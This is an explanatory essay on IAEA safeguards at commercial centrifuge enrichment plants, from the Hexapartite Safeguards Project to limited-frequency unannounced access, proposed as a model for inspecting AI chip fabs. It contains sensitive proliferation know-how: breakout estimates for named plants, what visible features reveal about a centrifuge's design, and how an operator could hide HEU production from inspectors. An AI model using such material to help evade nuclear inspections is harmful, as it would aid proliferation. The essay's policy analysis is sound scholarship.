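# Safeguards at commercial uranium enrichment plants as a model for chip fabs

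## What is an enrichment plant, what is a chip fab, and what is secret in each?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 above its natural 0.711%. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to a few percent, and most of the plants that supply it use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose design their owners keep secret. The same machines can enrich uranium to the level needed for a nuclear weapon, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check many of these plants. The IAEA verifies states' promises to keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its checking of these plants, called safeguards, follows an approach that six governments and two inspectorates agreed on in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project of 1980–1983. In most states, safeguards are based on a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which puts all of the state's nuclear material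 under inspection.

Some proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence call for fabs, the factories that make advanced chips, to give comparable proof that they make no undeclared chips. Fabs also have trade secrets, and enrichment plants are an existing example of outsiders inspecting a site whose owner wants to keep its contents secret. How far that example applies to fabs depends first on what each kind of plant does and what it keeps secret.

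### From feed cylinder to product cylinder

Uranium arrives at an enrichment plant as uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature and becomes a gas when mildly heated. *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics* (Whitaker, 1990), a training manual for new IAEA inspectors, describes its path through the plant. Workers weigh each steel cylinder of feed, store it, and later connect it to a feed station, from which the gas flows through pipes into the cascade halls. There it enters a centrifuge, a thin-walled rotor spinning in a vacuum inside a fixed casing. The spin pushes the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, toward the wall, so the gas nearer the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. A vertical circulation inside the rotor carries the richer gas to one end and the poorer gas to the other, and stationary scoops at each end draw the gas off.

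In Whitaker's worked example, a single centrifuge enriches natural uranium only from 0.71% to 0.87% uranium-235. Plants therefore connect centrifuges in a series of stages, each of which passes its enriched gas up to the next stage and its depleted gas back down. Each centrifuge also handles less than 2 kg of uranium a day, so every stage needs many of them side by side, and the whole arrangement is called a cascade. Whitaker's example uses eleven stages and 7,896 centrifuges to reach 2.87%, with the most centrifuges at the stage where the feed enters and fewer toward either end. Each day 463 kg of uranium goes in, and 80 kg comes out as enriched product and 383 kg as depleted uranium, or tails.

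The product and tails flow to withdrawal stations, where they solidify in separate cylinders. The operator samples and weighs the product, sometimes blends it to a customer's specification, and ships it to a fuel manufacturer. The tails may stay in an outdoor yard for years. A real plant of this size would split its machines among many small cascades running in parallel, so that staff can shut one down for repair while the others run, or produce uranium at several enrichment levels at once.

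Plants sell separation more than they sell uranium, and the unit for it is the separative work unit (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of tails, with uranium-235 fractions f, p and w, the separative work is

ΔU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

The function V has no physical meaning, but it is useful because the resulting number tracks the effort the plant expends. In a centrifuge plant, that number is proportional to the number of machines of a given design. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3%, with tails at 0.25%, takes 5.98 kg of natural feed and 3.8 SWU.

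The capacity of large plants is measured in tonnes of SWU a year, where a tonne is 1,000 SWU. Georges Besse II in France has a capacity of 7,500 tonnes, Almelo in the Netherlands had 5,100 in 2025, and Gronau in Germany has 3,400, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026). Almelo and Gronau belong to Urenco, a company with British, Dutch and German roots, which produces 17,200 tonnes a year across all its sites, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026). Both plants have grown since 1990, when Whitaker put Almelo at 1,400 tonnes and Gronau at 500.

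### Why a fuel plant could make weapons material

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary classifies uranium enriched to less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched uranium (LEU), which would need further enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. Uranium at 20% or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which the agency counts as directly usable in a bomb, although weapons designers prefer closer to 90%.

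Most of the separative work needed to enrich natural uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 3%. By Whitaker's rules of thumb, fueling a large reactor for a year takes about 100,000 separative work units (SWU), and making a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 200 SWU. A plant just big enough to fuel one large reactor could therefore, in principle, supply the separative work for about 500 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year.

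According to the formula, with tails at 0.25% throughout, making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes 195 kg of natural uranium, nearly all of it unwanted uranium-238. Once enrichment reaches 3%, only 33 kg of material is left to process and 60% of the separative work is done. At 5%, the usual ceiling for reactor fuel, 19 kg is left and 72% of the work is done. Most of the work therefore goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the start, which every maker of reactor fuel does routinely.

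An operator who wanted to make HEU could use the same centrifuges but would need to pass the gas through more stages, either by joining cascades end to end or by feeding the product back in for another round. Whitaker tells trainee inspectors that the centrifuges in a cascade are physically identical, and that nobody can tell by looking at one how enriched the gas inside it is. A centrifuge plant could also switch to making HEU quickly, because a cascade holds very little gas and settles into steady operation in under an hour. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, in which compressors force the gas through porous barriers, needs 10 to 40 days to reach steady operation.

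### What inspectors must detect

*International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, the IAEA's 2019 guide for designers and builders, lists three things that inspectors must be able to detect in good time.

One way for an operator to cheat is diversion, which means removing some of the plant's declared uranium, whether natural, depleted or low-enriched. The records then show more uranium than the plant holds, so the operator must hide the difference by falsifying a weight or a measurement, or by filling a cylinder with something else.

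Another is undeclared production from undeclared feed, in which the operator brings in uranium that appears in no record, enriches it to the plant's ordinary level, and takes it out. The accounts still balance because no declared uranium is missing. The product would be ordinary LEU, which is useless for a weapon without further enrichment, but a secret plant elsewhere could enrich it to the level a weapon needs, with well under half of the total separative work left to do.

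The last is enrichment above the declared maximum, especially the production of HEU. This would involve small quantities but have the most serious consequences.

To plan inspections around these objectives, the agency needs an amount of material and a time. The amount is the significant quantity, which the IAEA's glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For HEU it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment. For uranium enriched to less than 20% it is 75 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two tonnes of uranium at 4% enrichment. These figures allow for processing losses and are not critical masses.

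The time is based on an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had everything else ready. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives one to three weeks for HEU in a pure compound and three to twelve months for LEU. It uses such estimates to derive detection goals of one month for unirradiated HEU and one year for LEU. The agency may relax these goals in a state where it has concluded that no undeclared material or activity exists. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) adds the degree of certainty: a 50% chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU within the year, and "high confidence" of detecting the undeclared production of 25 kg in HEU within the month.

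The one-month goal is still in force. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency cited the goal to Iran at the end of July 2025 and said that the check of the country's HEU was already overdue. Inspectors had been unable to verify the HEU since the military attacks in June.

A month is a long time for a big plant, though. That figure reflects the time needed to work the metal once the HEU exists, and has little to do with how fast a modern plant could make the HEU. At 200 SWU per kilogram, a significant quantity of HEU takes about 5,600 SWU. Georges Besse II performs that much separative work in six and a half hours, and Gronau in about fourteen. Neither plant could switch to HEU that fast, because its operators would first have to rearrange the flow of gas, but the comparison suggests that a small share of either plant's capacity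 would be enough to produce that amount within a month. The IAEA's 2019 guide says that the time needed to produce a significant quantity could be shorter than safeguards planners had previously assumed.

### Why the owners hide the machines

Inspectors would find all this easier if they could study the centrifuges at leisure. The owners object for two reasons.

The first reason for secrecy is commercial. A centrifuge's output is proportional to the length of its rotor and rises steeply with the speed of the rotor wall, so designers, in Whitaker's account, aim for the longest and fastest rotor at the lowest price. A faster wall needs a stronger, lighter material that can also withstand a very corrosive gas. A longer rotor passes through speeds at which it vibrates violently, and it may destroy itself while accelerating unless the bearings damp the motion. In 1990 European and Japanese machines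 yielded 5 to 30 SWU a year each, and American designs up to ten times as much. A company that has solved these problems can undercut one that has not, so it has good reason to keep the solution secret.

The second reason is that a state with the design could secretly build its own plant. A centrifuge plant is small, uses a small fraction of the electricity that gaseous diffusion needs, and gives off correspondingly little heat. Boyer (2014) points out in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that this makes a clandestine plant hard to find. The technology used to be confined to some of the nuclear-armed states and a few stable states without nuclear weapons. Then the network around A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, spread it to other countries, including Iran and Libya. An inspectorate recruits from many countries, including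 some that would like to have the design, so a careless inspection could contribute to the proliferation that inspections are meant to contain.

A visitor walking past would not see the bearings or the scoops, because the casing hides the rotor. But an engineer could still work out a fair amount from what is visible, using the relationships in Whitaker's manual. The height of the casing gives the maximum length of the rotor. Dividing a hall's capacity by the number of machines in it gives the output of each. The pipework shows how many stages the cascade has, and fewer stages for the same enrichment mean a better machine.

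Even the power supply is informative, because the motor runs on current whose frequency matches the speed of the rotor. The wall of a rotor 15 cm across turning 1,000 times a second moves at about 470 metres a second, which is too fast for the aluminium alloys that Whitaker describes but within reach of maraging steel, a strong nickel steel. Someone who saw the rotor's diameter and the current's frequency could therefore narrow down the material. None of this amounts to a blueprint, but a competitor could learn how far behind it was, and a would-be builder could avoid some false starts.

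### Inside a leading-edge fab

A fab makes chips on wafers, which are discs of very pure silicon, 30 cm across in modern plants. Some chip companies own fabs, but many, including Nvidia, only design chips and pay a foundry to make them. The largest foundry, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the processors that run advanced AI systems, and only a handful of companies can manufacture chips at or near that level.

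Wafers travel through the fab in lots, usually of 25, inside a sealed box that moves from machine to machine on an overhead rail. One machine lays down a thin film. Another coats it with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto that layer using a mask, a plate that holds the design for one layer of the chip. Other machines etch away material, implant impurities or polish the surface flat, with cleaning and measurement in between. The lot then repeats the cycle for the next layer. A leading-edge chip has dozens of layers, so a lot goes through many hundreds of steps, more than a thousand in the newest processes, and returns to some machines many times. The whole process takes around three months, often longer.

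Lots for different customers go through the same machines. In one afternoon, an etching tool may work on a phone processor, then an AI chip, then a test wafer for the fab's own engineers. Factory software tracks each lot's location, its next step and the machine settings for that step. A finished wafer of the largest AI processors carries about sixty of them, so one lot holds around 1,500, including defective ones. Other plants usually cut up the wafers and package the chips, which for AI processors includes joining them to stacks of fast memory.

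Textbooks describe the general sequence of steps, and suppliers sell similar machines to rival fabs, but how a company uses the machines is secret. A process recipe specifies the temperature, pressure, gas flow and timing of a single step, and engineers spend years tuning hundreds of recipes to work together. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function, is closely guarded because it reveals the maker's costs and how well it has mastered the process. Order volumes are also confidential, since a rival or investor could infer a customer's sales plans from them.

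A foundry also holds chip designs that belong to its customers. It receives the full layout of a chip, often long before the product is on sale, and promises by contract to show it to nobody. The masks carry that layout in physical form. A visitor who saw only closed machines in a cleanroom would learn rather little, but one who copied the recipe files or the masks would have most of what a competitor wants.

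Treaty proposals turn to fabs because training the most capable AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips running together. An agreement to limit or supervise such training would need some account of how many of these chips exist and who holds them. Chips are small, valuable and easy to move once they leave the factory, and a government could gather them in an undeclared data centre. Leading-edge fabs are few, enormous and impossible to conceal for long. Counting chips where they are made therefore looks simpler than finding them afterwards, provided the count is complete. It could be incomplete if a declared fab carried out an undeclared run, making chips on the same machines and by the same recipes as the rest but leaving them out of its declarations.

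## How did the technology holders come to let inspectors in?

By the time the IAEA turned to commercial centrifuge plants, governments had already agreed on a good deal about how inspectors should treat industrial secrets. States without nuclear weapons that join the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The model for these agreements, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, dated June 1972, has no separate rules for enrichment. The agency's older system from the 1960s, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), had annexes for reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication plants, but it had no separate rules for enrichment either. Centrifuge owners and inspectors therefore had to argue from general clauses that could support either side.

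### What the model agreement already allowed

On routine inspections, paragraph 76 limits inspectors to the plant's records and to "strategic points", so they have no general right to walk around. The state and the agency choose these points beforehand and list them in the Subsidiary Arrangements, which include a "facility attachment" for each plant. The reasoning, in paragraph 6, is that instruments at a few well-chosen places should be able to follow the flow of uranium, as far as technology permits.

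Several clauses deal with secrets directly. Under paragraph 5, the agency must take every precaution to protect the commercial and industrial secrets that its staff learn. Under paragraph 8, it may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and a state need not hand over drawings that it regards as particularly sensitive. Inspectors read these on the state's premises, and the state must keep them available for further inspection. A state can also object to individual inspectors, though the agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, may take up the matter if repeated refusals impede inspections. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

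A clause in paragraph 46 comes closest to addressing the problem of the cascade hall. At a state's request, the agency may draw a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors would then measure the uranium entering and leaving the area and compare the two. The clause doesn't bar them from going inside, but an owner could reasonably argue that there is little point in drawing the boundary if inspectors may cross it.

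Other provisions favour the inspectors. A plant that handles only uranium enriched to 5% or less normally gets a week's notice of a routine inspection, which would give a dishonest operator time to hide evidence. Paragraph 84 therefore allows the agency to make some of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The agency must still take the operator's plans into account and, where practicable, tell the state the general periods in which to expect these visits. If the agency finds that it lacks the information to do its job, it can seek a special inspection beyond the strategic points. The state has to agree to the extra access, and disputes go to the Board or to arbitration.

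Until the two sides have settled the strategic points, inspectors may go to any location where the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. A running cascade contains uranium, so on a plain reading inspectors may enter the cascade hall. But if the state concludes that unusual circumstances call for tighter limits, the two sides must promptly work out an arrangement that still lets the agency do its work. The model agreement has no provision for cases where they fail to do so promptly.

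### Turned away at Almelo

These questions became practical for the European plants in 1977. Euratom, the atomic energy organisation of the European Communities, had its own inspectors, who checked civilian nuclear material in its member states. According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Euratom and the IAEA signed an agreement in 1973 that adopted the essentials of the model text and entered into force in 1977. Euratom would keep inspecting, and the IAEA would verify its work. Other countries complained that Europe was in effect inspecting itself.

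Urenco's plant at Almelo was one of the first places where the new arrangement ran into trouble. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, includes a former IAEA official's account. An inspector on his staff, Ken Sanders, had come from the US Department of Energy. When the inspectors asked to enter the plant, their hosts refused but said they were welcome to stay outside. The official recalls that from there, the inspectors could not rule out that someone was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

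Inspectors could not rule out HEU production by weighing cylinders outside the hall, because the declared accounts would still balance if the operator made HEU from undeclared feed. The evidence would be inside the hall, as an extra feed point, altered pipework or radiation from the HEU.

The official says that this refusal led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project (HSP). He is speaking many years later and gives no date for the visit. He also places his own negotiations over the project in 1985, two years after it ended, so he probably means the work of putting its results into practice. The dispute was also older than the visit. Walker (2017) points out in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements among states and inspectorates, particularly over access to sensitive areas, had held up a model approach for centrifuge plants for more than a decade. It seems more likely that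 the refusal at Almelo made a long-standing problem impossible to postpone.

### The parties and their aims

The six governments that held the technology were those of the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia. They began discussing the problem together in 1979, and at first it was doubtful whether they would even agree to negotiate. They formally created the HSP in November 1980, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984). Joerg Menzel led the American delegation and based his article on the text that the project produced. The IAEA and Euratom took part as the two inspectorates.

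Part of the doubt concerned American motives. According to SIPRI, the United States had offered other countries help with reactors from the 1950s while keeping enrichment to itself. It feared that national enrichment plants would give their owners direct access to weapons-grade uranium, and it knew that countries without them would have to buy enriched uranium from America. In 1960 it classified its centrifuge research and asked Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same. Those three countries later founded Urenco to have a supply independent of the United States. In the late 1970s the United States promoted the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large study of nuclear fuel technologies, and other governments wondered whether it was really meant to stop countries without nuclear weapons from building enrichment and reprocessing plants. An American interest in how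 inspectors should treat centrifuge plants could easily look like another attempt to keep enrichment out of other countries' hands.

The United States wanted safeguards that addressed undeclared material and activities as well as the uranium a state declared. It was also planning a large centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. As a nuclear-weapon state, it had no duty under the NPT to accept inspectors there, but it had volunteered to open civilian plants to the IAEA under an agreement that entered into force in December 1980.

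West Germany and Japan, unlike the Americans, held that NPT safeguards were not meant to deal with undeclared material or activities. The IAEA's model agreement can be read to support this position. In its first paragraph, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nobody diverts such material to weapons. If "such material" means what the state has declared, inspectors need only track declared uranium and check that none goes missing. If "all" includes material that the state should have declared but did not, they have to look for that too. The difference is large at an enrichment plant, because two of the three ways of cheating there, making extra LEU and making HEU, can be done with undeclared feed.

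The Netherlands hosted the disputed plant. Britain was its partner in Urenco and, like the United States, a nuclear-weapon state that the NPT did not require to accept inspections. Australia had centrifuge technology but no commercial plant, so it presumably had less at stake than the others. The IAEA needed an approach that would let it reach a conclusion about HEU that it could defend in public. Euratom, whose inspectors worked in the same European plants, had to fit their work into whatever approach the IAEA adopted.

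### From 290 combinations to ten strategies

The project assigned the plant's material balance to Team 3 and access to the cascades to Team 4. In April 1981 the Americans gave Team 4 a study of their planned plant, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981). The study shows how the delegations could discuss access without first agreeing on its purpose.

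Frequent visits to the cascade floor would yield most of the relevant safeguards information, according to Gordon and colleagues, but could also expose the most technology. They therefore looked for ways to get the information from elsewhere, or to have someone other than the inspectors hold the instrument. Their basic tools were radiation monitors, since uranium emits gamma rays and neutrons that can reveal HEU inside a pipe or a machine. They considered using the monitors to confirm that there was no HEU and to confirm the declared amounts of uranium. They considered measuring from the cascade floor, the utility bays at the ends of the building, the overhead crane bays, the roof, and ports in the wall.

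There were five types of fixed monitor and three ways of dividing the work. Inspectors could install and maintain the monitors themselves, install them and leave maintenance to the plant's staff, or leave both to the staff and check the result remotely. That gives 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 150 combinations. There were seven types of portable monitor and two ways of using them. An inspector could carry the instrument, or a plant employee could carry a sealed one while the inspector waited outside. That adds 7 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 140 combinations, for a total of 290.

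Gordon and colleagues rejected 171 of these as irrelevant to their purpose, 26 as impracticable and 9 as ineffective, which left 84. They grouped those that needed similar access into 14 preliminary strategies. They then merged six pairs of similar strategies and added two that combined fixed and portable instruments. The resulting ten strategies fall into five pairs.

| Who uses the instruments, and where (two strategies in each row) | Estimated entry by inspectors |
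|---|---|
| Inspectors carry portable instruments, on the cascade floor or on the overhead crane | Weekly to monthly |
| Inspectors install fixed monitors, on the cascade floor or in the crane bays | Quarterly to annually |
| Inspectors do both, in either place | Quarterly |
| Plant staff install or carry the instruments, in either place, with remote checks | Little or none |
| Monitors stand on the roof or look in through ports in the wall | Little or none |

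On these estimates, fixed monitors would reduce inspectors' entry from as often as once a week to a few times a year. Keeping inspectors out altogether looked harder. If a plant employee carried the instrument, the inspector would need proof of where it had been. Gordon and colleagues thought this approach was the most technically difficult and perhaps impracticable. They rejected one version, in which an employee walked around with a video camera on the inspector's instructions, because the employee could easily misrepresent what the camera showed. Even the strategies in the last two rows might require an occasional visit to confirm that their assumptions still held.

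The study sorted the ten strategies but did not establish that any of them would work or that an operator could accept it. Many of the judgments came from a small group at Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the US government's enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, after discussions with specialists at three national laboratories. Some rested on preliminary calculations and very little experiment. The study did not cover approaches with no access at all, which Team 4 was to take up later. It did give the delegations options between accepting and refusing access. A government that would never accept weekly visits to the cascade floor could still discuss quarterly ones, or ask what a monitor on the crane would show.

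### A quarrel inside Urenco

The hardest bargaining of the first year was among the three Urenco governments, which tried to bring a common position to the HSP. They had little choice, because the company's founding treaty, the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, assigns politically sensitive questions, including safeguards, to a joint committee of the three. Each government has a veto there, according to SIPRI.

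Walker traced these efforts through documents that the American, British and German governments have since released. He found that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had great difficulty reconciling their views on the main issues, that trying to do so caused considerable tension, and that they sometimes failed. By late 1981 relations were so bad that London and Bonn took seriously a Dutch threat to conclude a facility attachment for Almelo alone, against both partners' national positions.

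The threat was credible because the Dutch government was the one with a plant under inspection and no agreed way of inspecting it. The IAEA's model agreement calls on both sides to make every effort to bring the Subsidiary Arrangements into force within 90 days. By late 1981 the Euratom agreement had been in force for more than four years, but the IAEA and the Dutch still had not settled the terms for Almelo. A separate deal would have been awkward for Britain and Germany because the centrifuges at Almelo used technology that all three countries shared, so inspectors there would also have learned about British and German machines. Walker's papers come from the other governments' archives, so they probably show the Dutch side of the quarrel less fully than those governments' fears about it.

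Walker writes that the partnership arguably got in the way of an efficient solution for Almelo, because three governments had to agree where one might have settled quickly. He thinks the case that it helped is stronger. In his view, joint ownership of the technology had its own non-proliferation value and, together with the limited access that the HSP painstakingly worked out, offered more than an approach negotiated without the partners would have. His judgment is plausible, although it relies on a comparison with something that never happened. A Dutch attachment would have covered one plant and left the British and the Germans with a precedent they had opposed.

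### The settlement of 1983

The project ended in February or March 1983 (accounts differ). According to Menzel's summary, the participants concluded that the best solution was to give IAEA inspectors limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA) to the cascade areas. Inspectors would enter only a few times a year, at very short notice.

The conclusion applied only to commercial gas centrifuge plants in states that belonged to the NPT. By leaving out other enrichment methods and countries outside the treaty, the delegations avoided the cases in which agreement would have been hardest. All six governments made diplomatic commitments to adopt the approach at their present and future centrifuge plants. Two of them, the United States and Britain, were nuclear-weapon states, which the NPT did not require to accept inspections.

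The six had agreed on an approach, but the IAEA still had to negotiate its application plant by plant. In 1984 Tempus, the head of the agency's safeguards department, reported in *Progress in safeguards* that the IAEA had begun these talks with certain states. Four enrichment plants in states without nuclear weapons were then under safeguards. Tempus wrote that the agency was still developing its approach to some of the possible diversion paths at that type of plant.

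### Agreement without a common aim

West Germany and Japan signed up without first accepting the American view that inspectors should search for undeclared activities. Yet the approach they agreed to looks as if everyone had accepted that view, since there is little other reason to let inspectors into a cascade hall unannounced.

One explanation is that governments that disagreed about the purpose of safeguards could still agree on the measurement. Suppose an instrument detects HEU in a pipe. If the operator made it from declared uranium, the operator has misused declared material, which is within the inspectors' remit even on the narrowest reading of the model agreement. If the operator made it from undeclared feed, it is within their remit on the American reading. The instrument gives the same result in both cases, so nobody has to decide in advance which reading justifies the visit.

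Undeclared LEU might have been more divisive, because extra production of ordinary reactor fuel is harder to bring under the narrow reading. But it mattered less to a discussion about cascade halls, because a cascade runs the same way whether or not the LEU it makes is declared. Gordon and colleagues therefore marked inspection of the enriching operation itself as relevant to HEU but not to excess LEU. Inspectors could detect the extra production only from indirect evidence, such as an unexplained feed point or a stock of cylinders. The delegations could leave open how hard inspectors should look for it and still agree on something useful.

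LFUA was also easier to accept because it required no new treaty. The model agreement already provided for unannounced inspections, strategic points chosen by both sides, escorts, and a state's right to object to an inspector. The HSP could combine these into a rule for cascade halls and write it into each plant's facility attachment. A government that disliked the American interpretation of the NPT could accept the rule without endorsing that interpretation.

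The British and American commitments probably mattered for commercial reasons. The NPT puts the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons. If the HSP had done the same, West German, Dutch and Japanese plants would have risked exposing their technology to inspectors while an American competitor did not. With all six countries under the same approach, no owner could complain that inspection favoured a rival.

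The six also had little reason to fear each other, since they were on friendly terms and each already had centrifuge technology. They shared the danger that a design would reach another country, and they cooperated against it outside the HSP as well. The Zangger Committee, a group of supplier states, keeps a list of nuclear exports that require safeguards. Its 1974 entry on enrichment was very general, but in 1984, after the HSP had ended, the committee added specific centrifuge components. Because the negotiators all wanted to keep the same secret, they could treat inspector access as a practical risk to reduce, which is easier to bargain over than suspicion about one another's intentions.

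The delegations had built enough trust early in the project to work together, but the details were hard to settle. That trust was still fragile in the mid-1980s, when the United States and the IAEA negotiated the facility attachment for Portsmouth.

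## What can an inspector do under limited-frequency unannounced access?

Under limited-frequency unannounced access (LFUA), IAEA inspectors walk through the cascade halls a few times a year to check that nobody has rearranged the plant to make HEU. When the IAEA (1985) described the procedure in a booklet on its work at different kinds of plant, its inspectors had so far worked only outside the halls, and it called the account preliminary. By 2010 the procedure was routine. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) found that the agency still used the basic 1983 approach, with some additions at Urenco's large plants, but took different approaches in China, Brazil and Iran.

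### The reference record and the facility attachment

Inspectors can recognise a changed pipe only if they know how the pipes ran before. The agency gets this knowledge from design information verification, in which inspectors check that a plant matches the design its owner declared. These checks can start before the builders pour any concrete, according to the IAEA's 2019 guide, and may take place as often as every month during construction (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). Inspectors walk the site with the building plans, photograph the work and look for anything the plans leave out. At this stage, they can still see pipes that a floor will later cover. Once the plant is running, the agency re-examines the design information at least once a year.

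The most important pipes are the headers, which are large pipes that carry gas to and from whole groups of cascades. Durst and colleagues advise designers to label and colour-code the headers, along with the cooling water, compressed air and electrical lines, so that an inspector can follow each header along its full length. Headers can run overhead in plain sight or below the floor under removable hatches. Where a header has to pass through a closed space, the IAEA wants an unbroken pipe there, with no valve where someone could add or remove gas. Inspectors must also be able to walk the hall from end to end to confirm its size, and Durst and colleagues warn against basements or concealed spaces next to it because they would attract suspicion.

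The photographs and drawings that record all this are sensitive. The agency normally keeps them at the plant in a locked enclosure that carries both its own seal and the national authority's, so neither side can open it without the other finding out. The inspectors can trust that nobody has altered the records since their last visit, and the owner knows that they have not left the site. Laser scanners make this storage more important because they record a hall in three dimensions, and Durst and colleagues note that the images capture intricate details of the design. Such detail can reveal a small change in the pipework, but it could also help someone copy the plant.

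The terms for these checks, and for every later visit, are in the facility attachment, the confidential document that applies a state's safeguards agreement to a particular plant. The agency usually writes the first draft, using the attachments of similar plants as models, and then negotiates it with the national authority and the operator. The attachment can specify which instruments the inspectors use and how often, what samples they take, and where they may put cameras. It also sets the terms of the first design check inside the cascade area. Durst and colleagues recommend that designers discuss a draft early, because at this stage the agency may make requests that require changes to the building.

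The rules vary because each plant has its own attachment. In some countries, inspectors may not enter the halls at night, at weekends or on holidays. Yet the approach was supposed to apply equally to all the technology holders, according to the conference abstract *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*. An owner who cannot read a rival's attachment has to trust that the agency asked as much of the rival.

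### Two hours

Inspectors should be inside the cascade hall within two hours of requesting access. Durst and colleagues count the two hours from when the agency notifies the national authority. Switzerland, which has no enrichment plant, set a two-hour access limit for unannounced inspections of its nuclear facilities in the *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021). The German text counts from the announcement, but an unofficial English translation counts from the inspectors' arrival. The two are the same if the inspectors announce themselves at the gate, but if they telephone from the airport, the operator may get a good deal more time under the English version.

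The two-hour limit on notice is meant to stop an operator from rearranging the cascades, making HEU and putting everything back before inspectors arrive. The IAEA listed this tactic as "restoration before inspections" in its 1985 analysis of how an operator might hide HEU production. The notice must also be long enough for an honest operator to find an escort, cover instrument displays, close up any machine that is open for repair and move loose parts out of sight. There is no physical reason to choose exactly two hours, so the figure was probably a compromise between these needs.

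Limited-frequency unannounced access works well against changes to the plumbing, because two hours is very little time to reverse them. To separate cascades that someone had joined end to end, workers would have to empty the connecting pipes, remove them, close the openings and test for leaks, since air that gets into the system reacts with the uranium hexafluoride and leaves solid deposits. They would have to do this at every connection, then get the pipes and tools out of the hall.

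The gas is easier to hide, since a cascade settles into steady operation in under an hour. A significant quantity of 90%-enriched HEU weighs about 41 kg as uranium hexafluoride, so someone could wheel it away on a trolley. If the plant already had suitable valves and connecting pipes, the operator might turn the valves back, flush the cascades with ordinary feed and have only LEU in the pipes when the inspectors came in.

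Inspectors therefore have to treat an unexplained valve or connection as suspicious even if it is closed and the gas is normal. The agency can also seal valves that should always stay open or always stay shut, and flanges, the bolted joints where someone could attach another pipe. The equipment that most concerns inspectors is also what lets an operator switch cascades between products easily. The IAEA's 2019 guide points out that a flexible layout may help the operator but makes the plant's configuration harder to verify.

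### Along the route

Inside the hall, an escort takes the inspectors along a route the two sides have agreed on. The IAEA divides what happens in a hall into work inspectors do themselves, work they may watch, and work the operator should conceal from them. A good route keeps inspectors away from the concealed work but still lets them see the pipes they need to check.

The plans for the Portsmouth plant show that this can be awkward. Gordon and colleagues describe process buildings with an aisle down the middle and four groups of six cascades on either side. Centrifuges and pipework crowded the rest of the floor, so the aisle was the obvious place to walk, but the cascades' depleted ends faced it and the enriched product came out at the far ends of the building. An inspector who stayed in the aisle would have been a hundred metres from the pipes most likely to contain HEU. Letting inspectors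 into only the service areas at the ends would have brought them to those pipes, but the owner would have needed a long, high wall in each area to hide the centrifuges.

On the way, the inspectors compare what they see with the photographs in the album. They look for extra pipes between cascades, new valves, and pipes that pass through the walls of the hall where the drawings show none. They also look for feed or withdrawal equipment. In the plants that the IAEA has in mind, the declared feed and withdrawal stations are outside the hall, so the operator would have to explain a gas cylinder or a cold trap connected to a header inside it. Inspectors look for this equipment because an operator could make HEU without changing the links between cascades, by feeding the product back through the same cascade. According to the IAEA's 1985 booklet, the operator would then have to install new points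 for adding and removing gas or rearrange the existing ones.

Visual observation has limits, partly because an open valve and a closed one may look alike. Gordon and colleagues judged that inspectors who relied on observation alone would have to visit often, and that inspectors who visited that often would do better to use a radiation detector as their main tool and observation as a supplement.

Inspectors do not see the rotors, bearings or scoops inside the casings. Durst and colleagues stress that the agency does not need to verify these parts, since none of them would show whether the plant was making HEU. Designers can fit covers over instrument displays that would reveal operating conditions. National authorities generally forbid the agency to install video cameras in the halls, although it uses them elsewhere in the plant. A camera would record everything in front of it for as long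 as it ran, whereas an escorted inspector can pass the same machines in a few minutes.

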